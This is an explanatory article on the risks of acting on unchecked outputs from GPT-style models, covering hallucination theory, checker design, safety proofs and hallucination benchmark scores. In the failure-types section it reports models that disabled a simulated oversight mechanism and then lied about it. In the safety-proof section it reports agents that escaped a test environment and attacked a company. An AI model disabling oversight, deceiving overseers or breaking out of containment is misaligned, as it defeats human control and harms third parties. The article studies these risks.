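# Unchecked use of GPT-style systems: the risks, and the methods of strict evaluation and control

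## What counts as using a generative model without checks

GPT-style systems, such as ChatGPT, are programs that use a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, to write prose, computer code or commands to other software. GPT stands for "generative pretrained transformer", and the transformer is the network design behind most current models. People use these systems for research, programming and customer service, and often rely on an output that nobody has tested. Since 2023, some computer scientists have argued that this is dangerous and that outputs should be strictly checked. Others usually reply that the models keep improving and that in many uses errors do little harm.

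Unchecked use means acting on a model's output, or letting it take effect, when no procedure has tested that output against a stated condition. A high benchmark score does not make a use checked, because the score comes from other outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists content filters among the parts of a finished system, but a filter does not make a use checked either, because an answer can be harmless by the filter's standard and still be false. A reader who skims a memo and finds it plausible has not tested it against any stated condition. If she looks up every citation in it, she has checked the citations but not the reasoning.

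### How the systems produce an output

A language model works on tokens, which INFORMS's *Trust … but Verify* (2026) describes as groups of characters that sometimes align with words. Peter Denning, in a 2023 column in *Communications of the ACM*, explains how GPT-3 generates text, using whole words for simplicity. The network receives the prompt and returns a list of the most probable next words with their probabilities. A second program picks one word according to those probabilities and appends it to the prompt, and the process repeats.

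Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and the network gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.80 and "Sydney" 0.15 (invented figures). About 15 runs in 100 will then name Sydney, in a sentence just as fluent as the correct one. For a longer passage the probabilities multiply:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

No term in that product represents whether the passage is true. *GPTs and Hallucination* (Waldo and Boussard, 2024) notes that developers also add randomness, through a setting called temperature, because it makes the text sound more human. Always choosing the most likely word would remove Sydney from this example, but where the most likely continuation is false, the model would repeat the error every time.

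Waldo and Boussard argue that a model's answers are so often right because people mostly use language to describe the world accurately, so the most common continuation tends to be accurate too. A model completes "grass is" with "green" because those words usually occur together, whether or not the grass in question is green. If this explanation is right, errors should cluster on topics where there is little training text or where people disagree. Waldo and Boussard gave five prompts to four systems every week from March 27 to April 29, 2024. When asked for two papers on an obscure topic in physics, the systems produced well-formed citations that were rarely correct in every detail. The trial was tiny, and developers were changing three of the four systems while it ran, so it illustrates the pattern but does not establish an error rate.

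Sampling a likely continuation gives no guarantee of a true one. Denning goes further and says that nothing built into GPT distinguishes truth from falsehood, which is probably too strong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which a model's internal activations carried signals about whether its answer was accurate. Its analysis, which includes proofs that certain errors must occur, traces the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of text rather than to word-by-word prediction. A model that predicts word by word would never state a falsehood if it answered every question with "I don't know".

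After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan et al., 2023) describes how developers collect people's judgements of outputs, fit a reward function to those judgements, and then adjust the model so that its outputs score highly. This made early models more truthful and less toxic. But the reward measures approval, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback made systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at producing correct answers. Scoring can also favour guessing over abstention (declining to answer). If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, so guessing scores higher on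 average than abstaining.

When training models on mathematics and code, developers can replace human approval with an automatic test of the answer. Many recent models also generate intermediate reasoning text before they answer, and by 2025 such systems had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. These are large gains in accuracy, but the automatic test ran on answers produced during training. When a user asks a new question, the model generates an answer by the same sampling process, and that answer is not tested unless somebody adds a test.

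### Four kinds of failure

The clearest case is an *invented fact*. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

A *misreported source* is real, but the model gets its attribution or content wrong. In Waldo and Boussard's trial, Google's Gemini credited Barack Obama with a line by the comedian Craig Ferguson, who had mentioned Obama earlier in the same monologue. The term "hallucination" covers both misreported sources and invented facts. It means a fluent statement, presented as fact, that is false or unsupported by its claimed source.

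A *wrong inference* can occur when every fact needed is already on the page. Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, asked GPT-4 about entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of several random variables taken together never exceeds the sum of their separate entropies:

H(X₁, …, Xₙ) ≤ H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ)

GPT-4's answer contained the correct inequality, that joint entropy is at most the sum of the individual entropies, but also the contradictory conclusion that joint entropy can exceed this sum when the variables depend on one another.

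The remaining failure is an *unauthorised action*. An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser or a payment service, so some of its output is carried out instead of read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a laboratory test in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. The test shows that this failure can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often it does, because the instruction encouraged extreme behaviour and the mechanism was simulated.

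These failures call for different checks. A birthday should be checked against a reliable record, and a quotation against the original document. Arkoudas points out that search can help with facts about this particular world, but the answer to a new logical problem can't be looked up, so somebody has to test the reasoning itself. An action must be compared with the permissions the user granted before the system carries it out, since a payment discovered in the log later may be impossible to undo. Asking the model again is a poor substitute for these checks. It would have exposed the wrong birthday, because the answers disagreed, but DeepSeek-V3 also counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, in all ten trials.

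### The argument and its premises

The case against unchecked use has five premises:

1. GPT-style systems sometimes produce wrong outputs.
2. Wrong outputs often look like right ones.
3. People, or programs, act on the outputs.
4. The resulting losses can be large.
5. Checks would remove enough of the loss to be worth their cost.

If all five conditions hold for some use, leaving that use unchecked is a mistake. The five conditions need quite different evidence, and much loose argument on this subject comes from proving one and assuming the others. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) helps separate them by distinguishing tests of what a system can produce, studies of how people interact with it, and studies of its wider effects on society. A benchmark may show that a model states falsehoods, but whether anyone believes them depends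 on who is reading and in what setting.

Few people dispute that outputs are sometimes wrong. The useful evidence is a particular model's error rate on a particular task, measured on benchmarks with trustworthy answers, along with any proof that the rate cannot reach zero.

Testing the claim about appearances requires experiments in which people try to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Examples are suggestive at best, though some are striking. Arkoudas reports that after he altered a small compiler (a program that translates expressions into machine commands) to make it incorrect, GPT-4 still produced a plausible proof that it was correct. *New sources of inaccuracy* (2025) proposes, as a question for research, that an authoritative tone may invite trust or shallow reading.

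Determining whether users act on outputs, and how this harms them, requires records of real use. One lawyer filed case citations that ChatGPT had invented, which shows that serious errors go uncaught. The case cannot show how common such errors are, because nobody records the uses that went well. Measuring the value of a check requires comparing the same task with and without it, and counting the errors removed, the good outputs lost and the labour spent.

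Arkoudas was an early proponent of strict checking. He gave GPT-4 21 reasoning problems, judged that it solved none, and concluded that using such models in software, science or engineering for anything beyond tedious tasks carried serious risks. His sample was small and hand-picked, and the Olympiad results show that his verdict no longer describes current models. His recommendation is less dated, because he expected models to improve and held that rigorous proof checking would become *more* important if their reasoning did. He does not explain why, but one plausible reason is that people give harder and more important work to a system that usually succeeds. Waldo and Boussard concluded more mildly that the systems suit many mundane tasks but that their output on obscure or polarised subjects calls for caution.

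The reply from improvement has real support. The press notice for the 2026 report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, states that hallucinations have become less common. The report itself still lists text free of false statements, with very high reliability, among the things most experts agree the systems cannot produce. Improvement lowers the error rate, and the error rate is only one factor in the total:

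expected loss = number of uses × error rate × share of errors acted on × average loss per error

If the error rate falls from 10% to 1% while use grows twentyfold, the number of errors doubles. Improvement would fully answer the argument only if error rates fell faster than use and stakes grew, and that has to be measured for each kind of use.

Some uses of a generative model are harmless and need no checks. Denning, who is no enthusiast, lists entertainment, first drafts and the discovery of unfamiliar material as uses where trustworthiness does not matter. The case for checking assumes that errors can cause large losses, so it does not apply to these uses. But a harmless use can become risky, for example when somebody runs the first draft of a program on customers' accounts.

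### Checkers and their errors

A checker is any person, model or program that accepts or rejects an output. The specification is the condition the checker applies. It may be written in ordinary words ("every quotation appears in the cited document") or in a formal language that a machine can process. Huang and colleagues separate verification, which tests a system against its specification, from validation, which tests whether it meets the user's needs. For example, a scheduling program may confirm that a proposed meeting falls in working hours when everyone is free, but the meeting may still be in the wrong week because the specification didn't include the week.

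A checker is *sound* if it never accepts an output that breaks the specification, and *complete* if it never rejects one that meets it. Accepting a wrong output is called false acceptance, and rejecting a right one is called false rejection. Bertrand Meyer, a software engineer, observes in *Communications of the ACM* that either property is easy to achieve on its own. A checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete, but both are useless.

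Meyer also shows that whether a tool is sound or complete depends on what someone decides to count as a violation. For example, a tool might wrongly label working code as code that can never run. If the tool only warns programmers about bad style, the mistake is a false alarm and the tool is incomplete. But if the tool automatically deletes such code, it has let a harmful change through and is unsound.

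Useful checkers often have neither property. Kiniry, Morkan and Denby acknowledge this about ESC/Java2, a tool that finds errors in Java programs, whose design balances missed errors against false alarms, running time and the effort of building it. To evaluate such a checker, one has to count the errors it misses and the correct outputs it rejects. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The checker catches 90 of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 45 of the 900 right ones.

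| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

Of the 865 outputs that pass, 10 are wrong, or about 1.2%, against 10% before the check. The price is 135 rejections, a third of them undeserved. In general, if a share *e* of outputs is wrong and the checker catches a share *c* of those while rejecting a share *f* of the right ones, the wrong share among accepted outputs is

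e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

How far an accepted output can be trusted therefore depends on the model as well as the checker. If 30% of a model's outputs were wrong, about 4.3% of those the checker accepted would be wrong. If only 1% were wrong, that would drop to about 0.1%, but some 85% of the rejected outputs would be correct. Meyer warns that programmers abandon a tool when its false alarms make the useful reports hard to find, so a better model can make the same checker more frustrating to use. The calculation assumes that a better model's remaining errors are as easy to catch as the old ones, which may well be optimistic.

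How the system handles the 135 rejected outputs matters as much as the catch rate. To keep the benefit of the check, it has to stop after a few attempts and refuse, or hand the question to a person. Retrying until the checker accepts something can undo that benefit. Suppose the 100 errors came from 100 questions the model always gets wrong, and the checker's mistakes are independent from one attempt to the next. Each wrong answer then has a one-in-ten chance of passing on each attempt, so all 100 eventually pass, and the error rate among accepted answers returns to 10%.

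## What theory proves about errors, tests and checks

The calculation above took the share of wrong outputs as given. Theorists have tried to prove how small that share can become, and what a test or checker can establish about it. Their results are easy to overstate because they rest on much narrower definitions of words such as "hallucination" and "trust" than the everyday ones.

### Errors that come from fitting text

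Kalai and colleagues study the base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained on human feedback. They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors. They generously assume that the training text contains no errors, then ask how often the model will generate a statement from E.

Their proof turns the generator into a classifier. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution, and are therefore valid, while the other half are random picks from E. The task is to label each statement valid or invalid. A language model assigns a probability to every statement, so anyone can use it to take this test: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

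generator's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text.

The inequality follows from the classifier's two kinds of mistake. The classifier accepts an error only if the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so if it accepts many errors, the model often generates them. If it rejects many valid statements, then much of the training text consists of statements below this threshold, and a well-calibrated model also places much of its probability on such statements. At most |V|/|E| of that probability can fall on valid statements, since there are |V| of them and each has at most 1/|E|, and the rest falls on errors.

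The bound is at its strongest in the example of a person's birthday that the training text never mentions. Suppose the text normally gives a date when birthdays come up. No classifier can then beat a coin toss at judging whether a date is right for this person, so its error rate is 1/2. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The bound implies that the generator's error rate is at least 1 − 2/364 − δ, which is over 99% if δ is close to zero.

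How often will a question concern a fact that the model never saw? Kalai and colleagues use an estimator due to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, about 20% of further questions from the same distribution will concern birthdays that don't appear at all. The base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. With *s* for the share of training examples whose fact appears once and *N* for the number of examples, the full statement, which holds with probability at least 99%, is

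error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers per question. The correction terms can put the guaranteed minimum error rate well below *s*. With *s* at 20% and δ at zero, the minimum is about 18% for 100 million training examples, but less than 8% for one million. The bound can't be raised much for large *N*, because Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate barely exceeds *s*.

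The theorem assumes that the right answers are random and independent, so nobody could work out one birthday from others. It also assumes that each fact has one standard wording and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training examples. Errors in the training text would probably push the rate up. The most important assumption is calibration. Kalai and colleagues show that δ should be small in a base model, because otherwise simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its fit to the text. Further training can undo this. In OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the model after reinforcement learning was less so.

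A model that answers "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person makes no errors of this kind. The bound allows this because the model's δ is large. Ordinary text contains birthdays far more often than admissions of not knowing them. Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case, a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for calculations, and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. The bound therefore explains where invented facts come from, but it sets no minimum error rate for a finished product.

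Other errors occur because a model is too weak for its task. For example, a model that uses only the last two words of a prompt cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of". If it must choose between "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time across the two prompts, however much text it was trained on. A model that uses more of the sentence does not have this limitation. Kalai and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's miscounting of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" to the same kind of weakness, because the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which generates reasoning before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Better models can therefore eliminate some errors, but they will still lack any fact missing from their training text until someone supplies it.

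### Why further training keeps guessing alive

If abstaining avoids these errors, developers could in principle train models to abstain. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models for rewarding guesses instead. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used the right-or-wrong grading described earlier, under which even a random guess at a birthday beats "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric might still rank admitting ignorance below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

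Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and to charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, a guess has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The table gives the result for a model that is 60% confident.

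| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | +0.6 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The September 2025 version of the paper prints a cost of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

Exams such as the American SAT once took off marks for wrong answers in a similar way. Kalai and colleagues add that the threshold should appear in the question and that established benchmarks should adopt it. If the threshold is explicit, one model can be best at every setting by abstaining more as *t* rises, whereas if it is hidden, developers have to compromise between answering often and answering safely. Kalai and colleagues concede that a penalty matched to real harm would be better still, but harm varies too much between uses for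 a general benchmark.

The algebra shows which response scores best, but it does not show that benchmark grading causes the guessing users see. Kalai and colleagues support that claim with a survey of benchmarks and a plausible explanation based on incentives, not an experiment. The rule also depends on the model's confidence being roughly right. A model that is 95% confident in a falsehood will state it at every threshold in the table. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful.

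### The inevitability theorems and the reply

Kalai and colleagues' bound concerns models that fit a body of text well. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the much broader claim that no architecture, training method or amount of data can eliminate hallucination. They treat a model as a computable function, one that some program can calculate, from questions to answers. Another function, *f*, gives the single correct answer to every question. A model hallucinates with respect to *f* if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong. Any wrong answer counts, whether or not it is fluent or plausible.

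The proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in some class, list all the questions, and write down every answer. Then define the truth so that it contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on. With three models, three yes-or-no questions and invented answers, the table looks like this:

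| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

Every model is wrong at least once, and the construction continues for ever. Xu and colleagues get infinitely many errors from each model by choosing, for each question, a true answer that differs from the answers of all the models listed so far. Model 3 is then wrong on question 3 and on every question after it. The list can include every model whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, which covers all existing language models. It can also include each model at every stage of its training, as well as models that review their own answers. Xu and colleagues conclude that self-checking and clever prompting cannot eliminate hallucination in any model. *Hallucination as a Computational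 Boundary* (2025) adapts the argument to models that output probabilities, by counting every answer as correct except the one to which the model gives the highest probability.

The order of the choices weakens the result. The proof fixes the models first and then defines the truth so that they fail, whereas the capital of Australia does not depend on what any model answers. However, Xu and colleagues also give natural tasks that are out of reach. For example, a list of all strings of length *n* made from two characters has 2ⁿ entries, over a million when *n* is 20, so a model with limited running time must fail once *n* is large enough. They also note that their theorem does not cover models with outside help such as a database or a calculator. That exception makes sense, because a calculator provides information about arithmetic, where the truth is already fixed.

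Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, give a version of the argument that doesn't rely on made-up correct answers. It uses Turing's 1936 proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a model had to answer yes or no to every such question and made only finitely many mistakes. Someone could then store the correct answers to the questions it got wrong in a table, use the model for all the others, and so solve the halting problem. The model must therefore make infinitely many mistakes. Mohsin and colleagues point out that users do ask such questions, for instance whether a loop in their code will terminate. But most loops that people write are easy to analyse, and a model that is allowed to abstain need not make any of these mistakes.

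Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) reply most directly in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept the theorem and strengthen it by constructing a single truth on which every possible model errs infinitely often. But they object that an infinite set can have a tiny probability. If the number 1 comes up with probability 1/2, the number 2 with probability 1/4, the number 3 with probability 1/8 and so on, then infinitely many numbers are greater than 20, but the chance of getting any of them is about one in a million. Likewise, a model might fail on infinitely many questions that almost nobody asks.

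Suzuki and colleagues prove that some training procedure can push the probability of a wrong answer below any chosen level, whatever the correct answers are and however the questions are distributed. Their procedure memorises the question-and-answer pairs in its training data, repeats the stored answer to a familiar question, and returns an empty string for any other. With enough data, it has seen nearly every question users are likely to ask. This agrees with the bound from Kalai and colleagues, since facts that appear only once become rare as the data grow.

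However, the amount of data needed rises exponentially with the length of the questions. An alphabet of 27 characters already gives more than 10²⁸ strings of length 20. Suzuki and colleagues show that such amounts are unavoidable without assumptions about language, and they don't offer the memoriser as a practical design. Their theorem also requires correct training answers and users whose questions follow the training distribution. An attacker who searches for questions on which the model fails violates the second condition.

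Neither theorem gives the error rate of an actual product. Xu and colleagues show that no model can answer every possible question correctly, which is a reason not to wait for a flawless one. Suzuki and colleagues show that this limit alone doesn't explain the errors people meet in practice, which come from the data or the algorithm. They defend ignoring very rare errors on the grounds that engineers routinely do so in information theory, but they admit that whether this is acceptable depends on the field. For example, one wrong answer in a million may be too many in a system that controls a reactor, though it wouldn't matter in film recommendations.

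### Accuracy, trust and the price of abstaining

Abstention has come up repeatedly as the way out, so it matters what a system loses by it. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a result about systems that may answer "don't know". They use three definitions:

- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain as often as it likes.
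- A system is *trusted* by a group of people if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a person can provably solve a problem, the system has some chance above zero of solving it too.

Their theorem is that no system can have all three properties. The proof borrows from Turing and from the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Let A be a system that judges whether programs always halt. In the simplest case A itself always stops and always gives the same answer to the same question. Panigrahy and Sharan then consider a program G that asks A about G itself and does the opposite:

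```
program G:
    if A(G) = "always halts":
        loop forever
    otherwise:
        return 0
```

If A answered "always halts", G would loop forever and the answer would be false, so an accurate A never gives that answer. G then reaches its last line and stops, so it always halts, but A has to abstain. A person who trusts A can follow this argument and conclude that G always halts.

The theorem extends beyond halting. Suppose A judges whether programs ever enter some harmful state, and A itself always stops and never enters that state. Then there is again a program that people who trust A can prove harmless but A cannot. Relaxing the accuracy requirement doesn't help much. If A may give probabilities that are off by up to 0.25, there is still a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 and on which A always abstains. Training a new system to handle G doesn't solve the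 problem, because the new system has its own version of G.

The result is less damaging to AI than the paper's title suggests. An accurate judge of programs is sound, in the sense used earlier for checkers, and the theorem shows that it cannot also be complete. It cannot give an answer about a program built around its own verdict, but Panigrahy and Sharan agree that it could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also speculate that such self-referring calls may become less far-fetched as systems grow more general. The result does not revive John Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that human minds can see truths which no machine can. Critics of that argument reply that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound, and Panigrahy and Sharan claim only that people can solve G *if* they are right to trust A; otherwise, the human proof fails too.

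### One output and all outputs

A developer who releases a system would like to know that it is safe on every input. A user needs to know only whether the output in front of her is right. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, a preprint, explain why these are such different things to establish. Take any check R(a, w) that a program can always finish, where *a* is a problem and *w* is a candidate answer. A Σ₁ ("sigma-one") statement has the form

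∃w R(a, w), "some *w* passes the check"

and a Π₁ ("pi-one") statement has the form

∀w R(a, w), "every *w* passes the check".

You can confirm that some *w* passes by producing one and running the check on it, but confirming that every *w* passes would mean running the check forever, unless you find an argument that covers all cases at once.

| Statement | What can show that it is true | What can show that it is false |
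|---|---|---|
| This theorem has a proof | One proof | An argument covering all possible proofs |
| This program never causes harm, on any input | An argument covering all inputs | One harmful input |
| This quotation appears in the cited document | A search of the document | The same search |

The last row is the easiest case, because the document is finite and the search always ends. Many checks on single outputs are like this. But if the output is a program, the user may need it to work on every input, and then checking that one output means showing that the program works on all of them.

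Tests can't prove that a program never fails. Kang and Kim quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's observation from 1970 that testing shows the presence of bugs but never their absence. Each passed test shows only that the program works on the input tested. If the inputs are a random sample, the results also support an estimate of how often the program fails, but a low failure rate doesn't mean that it never does.

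Turing's theorem shows that no program can judge halting correctly in every case, and the program G above provides the proof. If A could not abstain, it would have to answer either "always halts" or "does not always halt", and G makes either answer false. The same limit applies to judging safety. For any program M, we can build a new program that first runs a harmless simulation of M and then, if M stops, does something harmful. The new program is unsafe exactly when M halts, so a procedure that could sort all programs into safe and unsafe would also solve the halting problem.

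A more capable AI does not change this. Kang and Kim consider a system in which a generator proposes candidates and an exact check tests each one, up to a limited number of attempts. The generator could be a language model that proposes proofs of a theorem or attacks on a program. If a candidate passes, the result is certain, however the generator found it. If none passes, the system answers "no", and when the problem is undecidable in general, that answer is wrong in infinitely many cases that do have a solution. A better generator finds more solutions within the limit, but a long run of failures still doesn't show whether no solution exists or the generator has not reached it yet.

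This does little harm in mathematics, where a failed search for a proof wastes only computing time, but it can do great harm in security, where defenders rely on the absence of a known attack. Kang and Kim give an example from July 2026, when agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's report, as Kang and Kim describe it, developers had tested and validated the environment. Each passed test was accurate for the case it covered, but the agents, according to the report, chained together several vulnerabilities that nobody had known about.

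Real computers are finite, and a machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so examining them all would in principle amount to a proof. Kang and Kim accept this but point out that nobody can carry out such an examination. A single kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits and therefore about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

One can still prove that a particular program is safe, because Turing's theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs. Mathematicians likewise prove individual theorems without a general method for deciding all mathematical statements. The usual tool is an invariant, a property of the program's state that holds at the start, remains true after every step, and rules out the harm.

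Suppose a program lets a language model make payments of up to £100 in total. The program keeps a running total of payments, starting at zero, and refuses any payment that would take the total above £100. The invariant is that the total is at most £100. This is true at the start, and no step can break it, because a refused payment leaves the total unchanged and an approved one keeps it within the limit. By induction, the program never overspends, however many requests it receives. The proof covers every output the model could generate, including those no tester would have thought of. However, it applies only if the running software matches this description, and it doesn't show whether the payments were sensible.

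A search for a safety proof can fail, because unsafe programs have no valid proof and, in any given formal system, some safe programs have none either. Kang and Kim therefore recommend designing a system that contains an AI agent so that developers can prove its safety before deployment, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards. The search method doesn't have to be reliable, because a program can check any proof it produces, so even a language model that often makes mistakes can propose one.

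## Measured error rates, and what a strict test requires

The proofs do not establish the error rate of an actual product, so somebody has to measure it. The usual tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. A score describes a model's performance on those tasks under that rule, and changing the tasks or the rule can reverse the ranking of two models.

### A benchmark that charges for wrong answers

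AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, measures how much a model knows and how often it guesses when it doesn't know. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then removed or reworded the ambiguous ones. The models answer without web search or documents, and each prompt includes an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

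Another model grades the replies. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. A correct answer earns one point, an incorrect answer costs one point, and anything else earns nothing. If *c* answers are correct, *p* partially correct and *i* incorrect, and the model abstains *a* times, then

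index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a score of zero means equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The penalty for wrong answers matches a threshold of 0.5 in the scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues, although the prompt does not include the threshold.

A score of zero is a low standard, since a model can reach it by declining every question. Jackson and colleagues point out that such a model would have ranked fourth among the 36 they tested. Even the most cautious model they tested attempted 42% of the questions.

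Artificial Analysis publishes two further figures beside the index:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The second formula leaves correct answers out of the denominator, and this has caused a good deal of confusion.

### What a hallucination rate of 86% means

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark and a very high hallucination rate. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* gives an accuracy of 57% and an index of 20 at the model's top reasoning setting, and a hallucination rate of 85.53% at the setting just below. Accuracy at the two settings differed by only one point, so the figures can be combined. For every 100 questions, the model's replies were roughly as follows.

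| Reply | Number |
|---|---|
| Right | 57 |
| Wrong | 37 |
| Partially right or declined | 6 |

Of 100 questions, the model answered 57 correctly and 37 wrongly, and on the other 6 it declined or gave a partly correct answer. The index is 57 − 37 = 20. The model gave wrong answers to 37% of all the questions and to 86% of the 43 it failed to answer correctly. Of its 94 definite answers, about 39% were wrong, and this is the rate that matters to someone who receives a definite answer.

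These rates can rank models in opposite orders. Jackson and colleagues give Claude 4.5 Haiku an accuracy of only 16% but a hallucination rate of 26%, far lower than GPT-5.5's. Per 100 questions, that means 16 right answers and about 22 wrong ones, which are 26% of the 84 it didn't get right. When Haiku gave a definite answer, it was therefore wrong about 58% of the time. Its hallucination rate is low because it declined so many of the questions it couldn't answer. A model that declined every question would score 0%. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results for August 2026, a small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%.

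Reporters confuse the index with the hallucination rate too. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon did have the best index, but Google's earlier Gemini 4 Argon had a lower hallucination rate on the same test, 4% against Carbon's 11%.

None of these percentages is an error rate for everyday use. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and tested each one on leading models to make sure the final set was hard enough. A product that can search the web, or whose users ask easier questions, should do better.

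### A year of scores

Artificial Analysis' launch announcement for *AA-Omniscience* (November 2025) reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The highest index score was 4.8 at launch and 54 a year later.

| Date | Leading model | Index | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 | 36% | 48% | 31% |
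| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 53% | 88% | 40% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 | about 55% | 50% | about 22% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 43 | 65% | about 63% | 22% |
| November 2026, new questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |

The last column is accuracy minus the index, and the figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones with the formulas above. The second row comes from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, the April index from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results for that month, and the last row from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026).

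Gemini 3 Pro took the lead because it answered more questions correctly, although it also gave more wrong answers than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models had a hallucination rate of 88%. Carbon's lead comes mainly from declining to answer. It gave a wrong answer to only about one question in 20, but left more than a third of the questions without a full answer.

The last step in the table, from 43 to 54, cannot be read as exactly 11 points of progress, because the benchmark changed. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis cut the benchmark to 3,000 questions. It dropped those that had become too easy and 600 that it had made public, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. It also uses a different grading model from the one Jackson and colleagues chose. Most models score lower on the new set, so easier questions do not explain the rise.

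Which model is best on version 1.1 depends on what a wrong answer costs. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score (the new name for the index) of 46, which implies wrong answers to 22% of the questions. Carbon was right less often but wrong on only about 5%. Charging *k* points for each wrong answer gives these scores:

| Cost of a wrong answer, *k* | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
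|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
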